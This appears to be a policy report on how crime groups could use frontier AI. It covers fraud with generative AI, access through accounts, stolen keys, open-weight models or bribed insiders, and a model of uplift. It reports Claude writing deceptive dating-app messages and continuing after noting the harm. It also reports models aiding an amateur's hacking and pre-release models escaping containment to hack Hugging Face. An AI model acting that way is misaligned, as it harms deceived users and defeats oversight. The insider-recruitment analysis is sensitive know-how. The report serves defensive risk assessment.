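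Gary Ackerman of the University of Maryland compared the Zetas with other violent groups that attempted ambitious engineering, including the FARC in Colombia and the Provisional IRA. He suggests that groups are most likely to attempt such projects when their situation changes, their existing technology can't cope, and they can't get what they need from outside (Rivinius, 2016, *Designing Danger*). The Zetas could buy every component they needed for a secret network covering half of Mexico, but nobody sold the complete network.

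Ackerman also lists traits that seem to go with success: willingness to take risks, a large and long-term commitment of resources, a specialized unit in a fairly safe place, persistence after setbacks, and expertise or easy access to it. A rich cartel that controls territory could have all of these except perhaps the last. Ackerman presents them as hypotheses based on a few cases, and his *Comparative analysis of VNSA complex engineering efforts* stresses that even capable groups may fail.

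### What cybercrime syndicates do differently

In a cybercrime syndicate, the people who hire hackers can usually hack. They can test a candidate, read his code and notice when he is bluffing. If he leaves, his colleagues probably understand his work well enough to continue it. A cocaine trafficker who can't hack has to judge a hacker by his reputation or by whether the container of drugs arrives.

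Syndicates also buy a lot, and the malware services that police targeted in June 2026 existed to serve cybercriminals. But groups get more from the products and hackers they pay for when they already have some of the skill themselves. A ransomware crew that loses its supplier can compare the alternatives, adapt one of them or write a replacement, while a trafficker who loses his only hacker has to ask other criminals for recommendations again.

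This is a reason to be careful with evidence about criminals' growing technical ability. The narrowing gap between criminal and state hackers that RUSI highlights is mostly a development among cybercriminals. Cartels will be able to buy some of that ability, but being able to afford a ransomware crew doesn't make a cartel as capable as one.

### Has hiring already filled the gap?

If crime as a service works as well as the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime suggests, a rich group can already hire most of what a frontier model would offer. That is mostly true for secure communications and break-ins at poorly defended companies. Traffickers have repeatedly found suppliers for both since 2011, at prices that are small compared with their profits. The hackers didn't need to be brilliant. A model that could do only what de Valk did would save a trafficking group some money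 and perhaps a few weeks of searching, but it wouldn't enable a new kind of crime.

Trust is a bigger problem than price for groups that buy skill. A Phantom Secure employee fronted ANOM for the FBI, del Toro Estrada gave up his own network, and someone connected to the Sinaloa Cartel told the FBI about its hacker. A group can threaten its specialists, but one who faces decades in prison may decide that cooperating with the police is safer. These examples exaggerate the danger, because the public hears mainly about suppliers who talked or were caught, not those who have worked quietly for years.

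Money improves a group's odds of hiring well only if the group can recognize a failure, just as repeated tries at a task with an AI model help only if the user can recognize one. If one freelancer in five is competent, a group that can see failures and hires five in turn has about a 67% chance of finding a competent one, compared with 20% for a group that can't see failures and so probably keeps the first person it hires. Failures in port hacking are fairly easy to see, because a missing container is hard to overlook. They were much harder to see with encrypted phones, and thousands of criminals ended up paying for a service that the FBI ran.

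Keeping skilled people matters little for a job that takes a few weeks. The Zetas came closest to keeping a skill for longer, but they were maintaining a radio system made of standard parts. If some of the missing engineers did end up working for them, that would suggest the Zetas had trouble finding enough willing staff even for radio work, which many people do legally.

Every specialist these groups hired applied known techniques to an unusual customer's problem, and none of the groups bought research. Hiring has probably closed much of the skill gap for tasks like these, but these cases offer little evidence that a group can hire people to spend two years on an unsolved problem.

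An AI model that could carry out an intrusion by itself would remove some of the difficulties of hiring a hacker, who might quit or testify in exchange for a shorter sentence. But a group that used a model through a company's service would have to send its requests to that company's servers, much as EncroChat's customers did with their messages. The group could avoid this by running a model on its own machines, if it had someone who could set the model up and tell whether it was working properly.

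## How do crime groups use generative AI now?

Crime groups have so far used generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request) mainly to deceive people. This takes little technical skill, since a scammer can simply ask a chatbot for a love letter in Portuguese. Fraud groups are the heaviest known users. There is much less evidence about drug cartels than headlines suggest, and a lot of it comes from the same few articles.

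### Invented partners and scam scripts

The best-documented case comes from Anthropic, which could see how customers used its AI model, Claude. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its section on scams describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps aimed at people in the United States. The studio advertised the service as fully human, but about three in four profiles in a user's feed were invented characters whose messages Claude wrote. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude produced roughly 2.36 million messages.

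That is about 170,000 messages a day. A person typing one message a minute for a twelve-hour shift would send 720, so the studio would have needed around 230 typists every day to send that many by hand.

Claude couldn't appear on a live video call or follow a user back on social media, so the studio hired gig workers to do both. It mixed their profiles in with the fake ones so that suspicious users would sometimes meet a real person. For each message these workers received, a smaller model from another company suggested three replies, and the worker tapped one. A third model made the profile pictures.

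Users bought coins to keep sending messages. Anthropic does not say how much they spent in total, and the figure of 25,000 includes everyone who chatted with a persona, some of whom may have paid nothing.

The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and nothing in a conversation revealed how the studio made money from it. Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, for example when a user mentioned a serious illness, but continued. A flirtatious message is harmless by itself, so a safeguard that checks one conversation at a time will probably miss this kind of fraud.

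Scam centers like the compounds of Southeast Asia now exist worldwide and involve hundreds of thousands of people, many of them trafficked, according to INTERPOL (2026). Scammers increasingly build sextortion, the threat to release sexual images, into romance and investment scams, often using scripts and AI-generated content. UNICRI's *Crime Justice Trends Quartely Q1 Q2 Jan June 2026* (2026), from the UN's crime research institute, reports that the syndicates running scam centers also increasingly sell fraud tools to other criminals. Anthropic found a small version of this business in 2025, when someone ran a Telegram bot that wrote dating messages for other scammers.

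Scam compounds probably use chatbots partly for translation. ThePrint reported that the compounds hold people of nearly 80 nationalities, and a model lets any of them write fluently to victims in a language they don't speak. Saving labor is a less obvious reason, because captive workers already type for almost nothing. AI doesn't seem to have made these workers unnecessary, since INTERPOL finds that the centers are still growing in number and scale.

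### From the first message to the payment

The compounds' typical scam is what INTERPOL (2024) calls romance baiting, a mix of romance and investment fraud that uses cryptocurrency. In a NewsNation interview reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Cartels about more than drugs* (2024), Robert Almonte, a retired deputy police chief from El Paso, described how such scams begin. A stranger texts the victim something like "How are you?", builds rapport, and later asks whether the victim would like to make some money.

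| Step | What the scammers do | What a model speeds up | What it doesn't replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Invent a person and collect contacts | Profile text, photos, sorting of personal data | Phone numbers, accounts, stolen data |
| First contact | Message many strangers | Writing and translating the messages | Ways around spam filters |
| Building trust | Chat for weeks or months | Nearly all the conversation | Some supervision |
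| Proof of identity | Offer a call or a social media profile | Cloned voices, altered faces | Often a real person |
| Request for money | Offer an investment or invent an emergency | Persuasive text, forged documents | A convincing place to send the money |
| Cashing out | Move the money out of reach | Very little | Accounts, brokers, money launderers |

Generative AI saves scammers the most labor in their long conversations with victims. Suppose chatting is 80% of the work in each scam. If a model does all of it, the same staff can handle at most five times as many victims, because the other 20% still takes as long as before. To grow further, a gang needs more people for video calls and more money launderers, which a large crime group may already have.

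INTERPOL reported in 2026 that "agentic" AI systems, which carry out a series of steps on their own, can plan and run an entire fraud campaign. This doesn't indicate how many groups use them that way. The dating-app studio had good models and plenty of technical skill but still paid people to appear on camera.

### How much money is involved?

INTERPOL reports that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional fraud, but its announcement doesn't explain the calculation. If well-run gangs earn more with or without AI, and are also the first to buy AI tools, comparing users with non-users would show a large gap even if the tools did nothing. AI may still raise profits a lot, but this figure isn't good evidence of how much.

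Estimates of total losses are also rough. INTERPOL cites an estimate of $442 billion worldwide in 2025, but warns that many victims never report fraud, according to Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion*. UNICRI gives estimates of up to $1 trillion for scams in 2024, according to a UN summary in Radio Santa Fe's *Crimen organizado se diversifica e infiltra cada vez más la economía legal* (2026). Losses are unlikely to have halved in a year, so the estimates probably used different methods. Neither counts fraud that used AI separately.

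Surveys can capture crimes that victims never reported. In a 2025 survey of 42 countries that UNICRI cites, 57% of adults said they had experienced a scam in the previous twelve months, and 23% said they had lost money. The 57% presumably includes many people who received a scam message and ignored it.

Fraud-related notices that police forces circulate through INTERPOL rose by 54% between 2024 and 2025, which could reflect more fraud, better cooperation or both. Since 2024 INTERPOL has supported more than 1,500 cross-border fraud cases involving $1.1 billion in lost assets, about a quarter of one percent of the estimated losses for 2025 alone. UNICRI cites an INTERPOL operation in Africa that led to 651 arrests but recovered only $4.3 million. Most fraud groups evidently have little reason to expect to lose the money they take.

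### Cloned voices and altered faces

In October 2026 Mexican authorities broke up an extortion ring that allegedly used AI to clone the voices of officials. Its alleged leader was treasurer of the state of Michoacán in 2012 and 2013, according to Aristegui Noticias' *Cómo un exfuncionario estatal de Michoacán montó con IA una sofisticada red* (2026). Jornal de Brasília's *México desmantela rede de extorsão que clonava vozes de autoridades com IA* (2026) reported that he and his relatives are suspected of impersonating officials and politicians since 2021 to demand payments, government jobs and contracts. Veja's *A investigação mexicana que desmantelou rede de extorsão que clonava vozes* (2026) described the whole family as taking part.

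If the allegations are true, the family fits the UN definition of an organized crime group. It apparently needed no research staff. Voice cloning was much harder to get in 2021, so the impersonations may well have begun without it. A former treasurer, unlike a stranger with the same software, would know which officials could plausibly ask for a contract and whom they would call.

Colombian authorities arrested five people in a visa fraud case and shut down several illegal call centers, according to OECD's *Transnational AI-Driven Visa Fraud Network Dismantled in Colombia* (2026). The network allegedly used altered faces, cloned voices and chatbots. The OECD's incident monitor uses AI to write its summaries, so the account of the arrests is probably more reliable than the description of the technology.

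Fake video seems less common than fake audio in extortion. *Use of Artificial Intelligence by High Risk Criminal Networks* (Juan Manuel Aguilar Antonio, 2025) describes simulated videos of assaults and captures, but says their volume is still limited. A phone call is easier to fake because only the voice has to be convincing, and a frightened relative may not listen critically.

### Forged documents, recruitment and money laundering

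Rodríguez (2026) reports in *Cárteles ya usan IA para extorsionar y falsificar identidades en la frontera* that the US National Counterterrorism Center has found that criminal organizations forge official documents to support trafficking and fraud. The center probably has better access to such cases than a journalist does. But forgers produced good documents long before generative AI, and someone would have to examine the forgeries to know how much the new tools improved them.

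Evidence that crime groups use generative AI for recruitment is weaker. Diálogo Américas' *Transnational Crime and Malign State Actors in Latin America* claims that criminals use algorithms to find and recruit vulnerable minors, especially teenagers without adult supervision. This could mean only that they post videos on TikTok, whose algorithm decides who sees them. Aguilar Antonio cites a Mexican study that documented more than 100 active recruitment accounts on TikTok. Those accounts are good evidence that cartels recruit online, but cartels can do that without generative AI.

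The evidence that crime groups use generative AI is weakest for money laundering. Aguilar Antonio reproduces a three-phase classification by TRM Labs, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, that puts automated laundering in the earliest phase, where AI has great potential but little actual use. Elsewhere, he writes that the Jalisco and Sinaloa cartels use AI to perfect their laundering schemes. The scheme he describes in most detail converts Sinaloa's fentanyl profits into yuan through cryptocurrency and underground Chinese brokers. The cartel needs brokers it can trust, but no step requires a generative model.

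### Do the Jalisco and Sinaloa cartels use AI themselves?

Aguilar Antonio makes the strongest claims about the Jalisco and Sinaloa cartels. He teaches at the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM) and wrote his study for EL PACCTO 2.0, an EU-funded program against organized crime in Latin America. According to him, Jalisco has specialized technology units that use chatbots and cloned voices for romance scams and extortion, while Sinaloa leaves such work to independent cells, which adopt tools without waiting for orders. He also writes that the cartels plan smuggling routes with algorithms and use automated messages to stay in contact with tens of thousands of victims.

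He argues that a strict hierarchy helps a group adopt new technology because leaders can order its use. This could be true of Jalisco, but he also argues that Sinaloa's loose structure helps it do the same. If both structures help, the argument is little use for predicting which groups will adopt AI first.

El Imparcial's *Estudio de la UNAM revela cómo el crimen organizado utiliza la Inteligencia* (August 2026) reported that a UNAM study found crime groups cloning relatives' voices and optimizing drug routes. The claims match Aguilar Antonio's so closely that this is probably the same research, published eleven months earlier, rather than independent confirmation.

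These claims spread in part from a short summary of its fraud assessment that INTERPOL published on March 11, 2024. In it, INTERPOL said that AI helps organized crime in general. In a separate passage on the Americas, it mentioned "emerging evidence" that Jalisco and two Brazilian groups were also committing financial fraud, but did not connect this to AI. The next day, Pulse News Mexico's *Interpol Warns of CJNG’s Financial Fraud Schemes* (2024) kept the two points separate but changed "emerging" to "increasing" evidence.

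NewsNation then combined them, reporting that, according to INTERPOL, Jalisco was using AI to expand its fraud and human trafficking. Almonte, the only person interviewed, talked about timeshare scams and forced labor but gave no example of the cartel using AI. The story became incident 725 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. The database's *Cartels* page lists only that incident, which has only that one report. Diálogo Américas, a US Southern Command magazine, also credited INTERPOL with the combined claim. The Watch, a US Northern Command magazine, republished the Diálogo article in August 2024.

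On August 26, 2024, the news site InSight Crime published an article about four ways AI was changing organized crime in Latin America. The next day, the news outlet Infobae ran a story based on that reporting, with a headline about Jalisco. Aguilar Antonio cites the Infobae story three times for his main claims about the cartel, including the one about its technology units. He cites incident 725 for the claim that cartels use cloned voices to stage fake kidnappings, but the NewsNation story doesn't mention voice cloning.

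Mexico Daily Post also covered the study in *CJNG and Sinaloa Cartel incorporate AI for digital crimes and logistics* (2025), describing it as appearing in the "official Zenodo repository of the European Commission and CERN". Researchers upload their own work to Zenodo, so a study's presence there doesn't imply endorsement, and a notice in this one states that it doesn't reflect the EU's opinions. A Radio Santa Fe headline in October 2026 attributed the spread of Latin American crime groups into the legal economy to AI, but in the article itself the UN attributes it to drug profits, knowledge of supply chains and corrupt contacts.

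The claims could still be true. INTERPOL's full assessment was for law enforcement only and may contain more than its summary. Some of the officials interviewed in nine countries for Aguilar Antonio's project may have known of cases they couldn't discuss publicly. Someone in an organization as large as Jalisco has very likely asked a chatbot to write a scam message, but that wouldn't amount to a specialized AI unit, and the public evidence for such a unit is poor.

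Part of the confusion comes from attributing other criminals' activities to cartels. Jalisco does commit fraud. The US Treasury's financial crimes office has described years-long schemes in which Jalisco and similar groups target American timeshare owners, as reported in AML Intelligence's *FinCEN Issues Spanish Translation of Notice on Timeshare Fraud*. The methods include telemarketing, impersonation and advance fees, all of which were effective long before generative AI. But other fraud groups in Mexico may have no connection to Jalisco beyond operating in the same country.

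| Activity | Who apparently runs it | Evidence that it uses generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fake dating apps | A China-based studio | Strong: Anthropic's own records |
| Impersonation of officials in Michoacán | A former official and his family | Moderate: allegations in a criminal investigation |
| Visa fraud in Colombia | A network with its own call centers | Moderate: arrests, but a machine-written account |
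| Timeshare fraud | Jalisco and similar groups | Weak: the known methods don't require it |
| Romance scams with bots and cloned voices | Jalisco, according to Aguilar Antonio | Weak: mostly press articles |
| Laundering of fentanyl profits | Chinese brokers working for Sinaloa | Weak: the scheme works without it |

Shared money launderers create a similar problem. A broker who moves money for both a cartel such as Sinaloa and a scam compound connects the two financially, but the cartel doesn't learn to run chatbots as a result. An analyst who treated them as one group would be describing an attacker with the cartel's money and the compound's experience with AI, and such an attacker may not exist.

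### Is there any sign of research use?

Fraud groups already had the scams, the victims' phone numbers and the means to collect payment, and they adopted generative AI quickly. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by March 2024 INTERPOL was reporting that large language models had made fraud campaigns more sophisticated without requiring advanced technical skill. By comparison, the first known cartel attack with a first-person-view drone came up to three years after such drones appeared in Ukraine.

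There is far less evidence that crime groups use AI to develop something new. The closest example is cybercrime syndicates using models in hacking. Anthropic's report describes five cases of worrying biological research, but the users were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm. The report's six cases involving conventional weapons came from China, Russia and Yemen.

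Anthropic's cases don't rule out research by crime groups. The company published the most notable ones, and its search of 30 days of activity for research programs looked at users associated with adversarial state institutions. That search found about 35 research efforts, but it would probably have missed a cartel's chemist with an ordinary account. Police might miss him too. RUSI's *4 Ways AI Is Shaping Organized Crime in Latin America* (2024) quotes Carlos Solar, a RUSI cybersecurity expert, who told InSight Crime that most police agencies in Latin America know more about "traditional analog" criminal organizations.

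The known uses also don't depend much on a cartel's wealth. UNICRI warns that AI and hired programmers give smaller groups a reach that once required more money and technical knowledge, and the family in Michoacán may be an example. A cartel with $50 million can't buy a much better cloned voice than the family could. Its money would matter more in a long research project, but none of the crime groups in these cases is known to have tried one.

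## How could a crime group get access to a frontier model?

A crime group that wanted a frontier model for a long project could use ordinary accounts held by intermediaries, steal or buy someone else's access, download an open-weight model, or recruit a person inside an AI company. An insider might copy the model's weights or let the group use the company's systems. The estimates below are rough and assume a trafficking organization with no hackers or AI engineers of its own.

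| Route | Cost | Skill needed | What the group gets | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts through intermediaries | Hundreds of dollars a month per user, plus the intermediary's fee | Almost none | The best public models, with their safeguards | Conversations, payments and the intermediary's identity |
| Stolen or resold access | Low, but the access can end any day | None to buy it, some hacking skill to steal it | Whatever the victim's account allows | Conversations, odd charges on the victim's bill, and a seller who can talk |
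| Open-weight models | The model is free; the hardware ranges from a desktop computer to expensive servers | Enough to install and run a model | A model some months behind the best closed ones | Nothing at the developer, perhaps a hardware purchase or server rental |
| An insider at an AI company | Probably millions of dollars | Recruiting skill, and expert engineers to run stolen weights | A closed model with less monitoring or none, perhaps an unreleased one | Access logs, camera footage, payments and a witness |

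### Accounts and stolen keys

A crime group could easily afford accounts. *Дослідники використали Claude з Anthropic для злому OpenAI* (Сизов, 2026) quotes Matt Fredrikson, head of the AI security company Gray Swan, as saying that tools costing $200 a month are enough for anyone to break into a company like OpenAI. One hundred such subscriptions for two years would cost $480,000, about 1% of the hypothetical cartel's $50 million.

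The group's identity is a bigger problem. US law prohibits material support to listed terrorist organizations, so a cartel on that list would need someone else to be the customer. Traffickers already use front companies to ship containers, and an office with a few software subscriptions is probably less conspicuous than a fruit exporter that hides cocaine in its shipments.

An unskilled user with an account can get a lot of help from a frontier model. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. His requests were often vague, and the models filled in the technical work. Together, the models flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions. Uren argues that this is because nobody can distinguish legitimate security work from criminal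 hacking without knowing the user's intent.

The main drawback for a crime group is that the developer has records of its conversations. A scammer who loses an account can open another, but a group that spends two years on one problem gives the developer two years of conversations in which to notice the project. The developer can also search old conversations once it learns what to look for.

Using stolen access shifts some of the suspicion to the victim. Anthropic found that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data theft and extortion collective, had stolen API keys, which let software use a model at the key holder's expense. The attackers used one key for roughly three weeks, during which they compromised a French retail chain and continued an attack on a nonprofit. If each key lasted that long, a two-year project would need about 35 keys, used one after another. A trafficker who can't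 steal keys could buy them, but he would have to trust the seller, who might be recording his messages or working for the police, as ANOM's seller was.

A criminal with either kind of account may not get the model's full capabilities. Anthropic says that safeguards on Claude Fable and Mythos, its most capable models, greatly reduce what they can do in harmful cyber tasks, and it found no malicious hacking with either model. The absence of known cases is encouraging, but it could also mean that the people misusing these models are better at avoiding detection.

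### Open-weight models and the lag

Developers of open-weight models never see what users do with them, so they have no records of that use. Some of these models run on a good desktop computer. The largest need servers that few individuals could afford, though a cartel easily could. The skills to install and maintain a model are common enough for a group to hire someone who has them.

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the task. Uren cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in late January 2026. On structured security tasks, the model was competitive with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both released in roughly the previous two months, but it was worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Moonshot released Kimi 2.7 Code in June, and Uren expected its better programming to help with some security tasks. In December 2026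 the best open-weight models were still some months behind the best closed ones.

A patient group loses less than a hurried one from the lag between closed and open-weight models. If the lag is six months, a group planning a two-year project could start with today's open-weight models and have the equivalent of today's best closed model for the last 18 months. The delay is a small loss for research but a larger one for hacking, because defenders can spend those six months fixing the flaws that closed models help them find.

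### What could an insider sell?

Corrupt insiders are the crime groups' strongest asset, as the port cases show, but they are less useful to the groups at an AI company than at a port. The model's weights would be the most valuable thing to steal, because a group that had them could use the model indefinitely, and the developer couldn't monitor its use or cut off access. But a closed model is built to run on its developer's own computers, and the thieves would have no public instructions or user community to help them. A group without AI engineers would have to hire some and trust them to keep the theft secret.

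An employee could instead run the group's requests on the company's internal systems. The group would need no engineers of its own, but its access would last only as long as the employee kept the job, and every request may leave a record with the employer. Someone who reviews suspicious accounts might be the nearest equivalent to a customs officer who selects containers for inspection. Developers probably have reason to supervise these reviewers as closely as they supervise the people who handle model weights.

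An insider could also sell algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, 2026). These are harder to protect than weights because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A cartel doesn't train models, so it could profit from the insights only by reselling them, for example to a rival company or a state.

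The experts in this RAND study rated human approaches and exploiting weaknesses in personnel and procedures as highly feasible for every attacker from OC1 to OC5. These routes suit a cartel that can recruit but can't hack. However, the rating is for obtaining techniques rather than model weights, and part of the risk comes from careless talk at conferences and parties, which requires no bribe.

### Would port methods work on AI staff?

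Engineers' high pay makes them much more expensive to bribe than customs officers. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November 2026, according to *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026). An employee who owned one-millionth of the company would have had $2 million in shares, roughly the top price quoted for bribing a Rotterdam customs officer. That employee would want far more than $2 million to risk prison and their career.

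The richest trafficking organizations could probably pay a $10 million bribe. But a stolen model, unlike a shipment of cocaine, brings in no cash to cover the bribe, so the group would be spending its own capital on something it doesn't know how to value.

Contractors and data-center technicians probably own few or no shares in the AI company, so a smaller bribe would tempt them. In Antwerp, €10,000 was enough to bribe an office clerk. Contractors and technicians also tend to have less access to sell. A technician may be able to handle a machine but not read the data on it, and a contractor may have access to only one tool. They would be most useful to a group that already had skilled hackers.

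Debt can make even a well-paid person vulnerable to recruitment. Gambling, addiction or a divorce can use up a large salary, and an employee whose wealth is in shares they can't sell yet may be short of cash. But a recruiter first has to find out about the debt, which is easier in a port where he knows the person's relatives.

AI engineers are easy to identify because many publish papers and list their employers online, but they are harder to approach quietly. Traffickers often recruit port workers through relatives and friends, and a cartel presumably has fewer such connections to AI researchers in San Francisco. If a stranger offers an engineer millions of dollars, the engineer is likely to tell the security team. Data-center technicians may be easier to meet through friends or family, particularly in a small town.

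Relatives abroad make an employee easier to threaten mainly if the crime group can reach them. A technician whose brother lives in a cartel-controlled town is easier to threaten than a researcher whose parents live in a safe city on another continent, so nationality is a poor guide to who is at risk. States can reach more people than crime groups can, and can offer them more. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, a Saudi official paid Abouammo, a Twitter employee, and he and a colleague gave Saudi officials private information about users, including dissidents. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022.

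A cartel trying to recruit an ambitious AI engineer has less to offer than a rival company does, because it can offer money but not much of a future in AI. Prosecutors charged Linwei Ding with stealing AI trade secrets from Google while secretly working for two Chinese companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. There seems to be no public case of a crime group recruiting someone at a leading AI company, although a successful one might well have stayed secret.

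Compartmentalization, which divides information and systems so that few people can reach all of them, is probably the best protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it the central principle for protecting techniques. They add formal insider-threat programs at the level meant to stop organized cybercrime, and Google's security level 2+ already includes such measures.

Suppose each person a group approaches has a 10% chance of agreeing and a 30% chance of reporting the approach, and otherwise refuses and keeps quiet. If the group needs one insider and keeps trying, the chance that somebody agrees before anybody reports it is:

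0.10 / (0.10 + 0.30) = 25%

If the theft takes two insiders, the chance falls to 25% × 25%, or about 6%, and with three it is below 2%. These figures are invented, and they assume that there are plenty of candidates who decide independently. If threats cut the reporting rate from 30% to 10%, the chance would rise to 50% for one insider and 25% for two. A cartel's reputation for violence, which an ordinary industrial spy lacks, might therefore help it more than its money does.

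### The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. OpenAI found the device on September 30, plugged into the back of a television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The company then put a camera in the room, which allegedly recorded the engineer checking behind the television. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports that he had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 and that the device had been in place for about two days.

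OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The complaint doesn't explain why he wanted the recordings.

If the allegations are true, a man who had been an employee for over a year still needed a hidden recorder to learn what executives were discussing. He wasn't authorized to enter the room, so he had to do something that cameras could catch. This is some evidence that splitting access among employees improves security, though nothing in the complaint suggests that organized crime was involved.

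Cathedral, a cybersecurity startup founded by former members of the US government's DOGE office, got into Anthropic's business systems without an insider. Its AI agents did this in less than 12 hours by exploiting flaws in other companies' software that Anthropic used, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). Anthropic said Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, so the 12 hours apparently doesn't include those earlier attempts.

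The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about advanced models. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *The Washington Post*, also lists some business contacts and basic user account records. According to Anthropic, the agents didn't reach customers' conversations with Claude, the code of its AI systems or the model weights. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day.

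Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the program's rules and exaggerating the implications for national security. Cathedral said it had kept its data access to a minimum. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the *Post*. He thought the problem was serious and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

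Salaries, job offers and internal chats would help a crime group recruit insiders, even though, as Anthropic fairly points out, its weights were never accessible. The records could show who works on which model and who feels underpaid, so the group would have to guess less about whom to approach.

Hacktron, a small security firm in India, is a better stand-in for hackers a cartel might hire than Cathedral, which has raised $160 million. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes how three Hacktron researchers used Claude to break into OpenAI. They compromised several employees' ChatGPT accounts on July 25, 2026, according to Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026). Jungco's *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* (2026) reports that they reached internal systems in under 72 hours.

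OpenAI fixed the flaws and paid a reward of $6,500. De Valk charged traffickers €500,000 for a smuggling package, so a crime group could easily outbid OpenAI for this kind of work. Access to staff accounts would not be enough to copy the weights, but hiring hackers may be a cheaper way into an AI company than bribing an engineer.

### Do open-weight models make theft pointless?

Uren argues that ordinary hacking no longer requires a frontier model, and that the man in Addis Ababa could have automated his attacks just as well on his own computer with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model. If so, a crime group would be foolish to spend millions and risk being exposed by an informer to steal a frontier model when it can soon download a near equivalent for free. This seems right for fraud, forged documents and break-ins at poorly defended companies.

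The case for using open-weight models is less convincing for harder work. Uren himself wrote in June that these models speed up expert users, but that attackers can't ask one to run a whole campaign. A trafficking organization lacks those experts, so it has more to gain from models that need little supervision, and closed models tend to develop that ability first. Uren also sees open-weight models improving quickly, so that advantage may not last.

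An insider might also provide a model that no customer can use yet. In July 2026, OpenAI's pre-release models escaped containment during a security evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A group couldn't get immediate access to a model like that through an ordinary account or a download. But most groups can wait, and a trafficking organization will probably look for an insider only if it has tried both accounts and open-weight models without getting something it badly wants.

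Theft makes more sense for a group that doesn't intend to use the model. A cybercrime syndicate could demand a ransom from the developer or sell the weights to a state. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates already do this with stolen data, and they posted one victim's records on a public website to pressure it to pay. If a syndicate posted a frontier model's weights, every other crime group could download them.

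## Can a model replace the research talent that crime groups lack?

A crime group with a capable model still has to act on the model's answers. How much it helps the group depends on what else the project needs and how good the group already is at those parts.

### The bottleneck argument

Take a criminal project with three parts. The group has to obtain the inputs, such as materials, equipment and premises, then do the technical work, and then deliver the result to a victim or a buyer. If any part fails the whole project fails, so the chances multiply:

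chance of success = inputs × technical work × delivery

An amateur and a crime group can be equally bad at the technical work but have very different chances of succeeding overall. In the invented example below, a model raises each one's chance of getting the technical work right from 2% to 20%.

| Attacker | Inputs | Technical work | Delivery | Chance of success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
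| Amateur without the model | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.02% |
| Amateur with the model | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| Crime group without the model | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.7 | 0.84% |
| Crime group with the model | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 8.4% |

The amateur and the crime group both become ten times as likely to succeed. The amateur's success rate rises from one in 5,000 attempts to one in 500, a gain of 0.18 percentage points. The crime group's rate rises from about one in 119 to about one in 12, a gain of 7.56 percentage points, which is 42 times the amateur's gain.

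Amateurs could still account for most of the added risk, because many more of them may try. If a successful attempt does the same damage whoever makes it, crime groups add more risk than amateurs only if they make more than 1/42 as many attempts. If amateurs made 10,000 attempts a year, the groups would have to make at least 239, and whether they would make any depends on the crime.

The figure of 42 depends only on inputs and delivery, since (0.6 × 0.7) / (0.05 × 0.2) = 42. A better model increases both gains but does not change their ratio. The crime group was already 42 times as likely to succeed before the model existed, so the model widens an existing gap in absolute terms.

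### Where the argument could break

The example assumes that the model helps both attackers equally, which may not be true. A model could also help an amateur find suppliers and plan a delivery, which a trafficking organization hardly needs help with. The group might gain less than the amateur on the technical work because its members use the model badly, or more because it can hire someone who knows what to ask.

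It also seems to assume that the three parts are independent, though multiplying them doesn't strictly require that. Murray and colleagues estimate the chance of completing each step of a cyberattack given that the attacker has completed the previous one, so the product is correct even if the steps are related. Choosing the numbers is the harder problem. The group's 0.6 and 0.7 presumably reflect its record with cocaine. If it doesn't know which equipment an unfamiliar project needs, its skill at buying and shipping equipment helps much less.

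A group with enough money to hire technical skill doesn't start at 0.02, so the model has less to add. But hiring could also increase what the model adds, if a mediocre specialist gets far more out of it than a novice does.

| Change to the example | Crime group's chance without and with the model | Group's gain as a multiple of the amateur's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84%, 8.4% | 42 |
| The model also doubles the amateur's chances at inputs and delivery | 0.84%, 8.4% | About 10 |
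| The model raises the group's technical step only to 0.05 | 0.84%, 2.1% | 7 |
| Smuggling skills carry over poorly (inputs 0.1, delivery 0.3) | 0.06%, 0.6% | 3 |
| The group can already hire skill worth 0.15 | 6.3%, 8.4% | About 12 |
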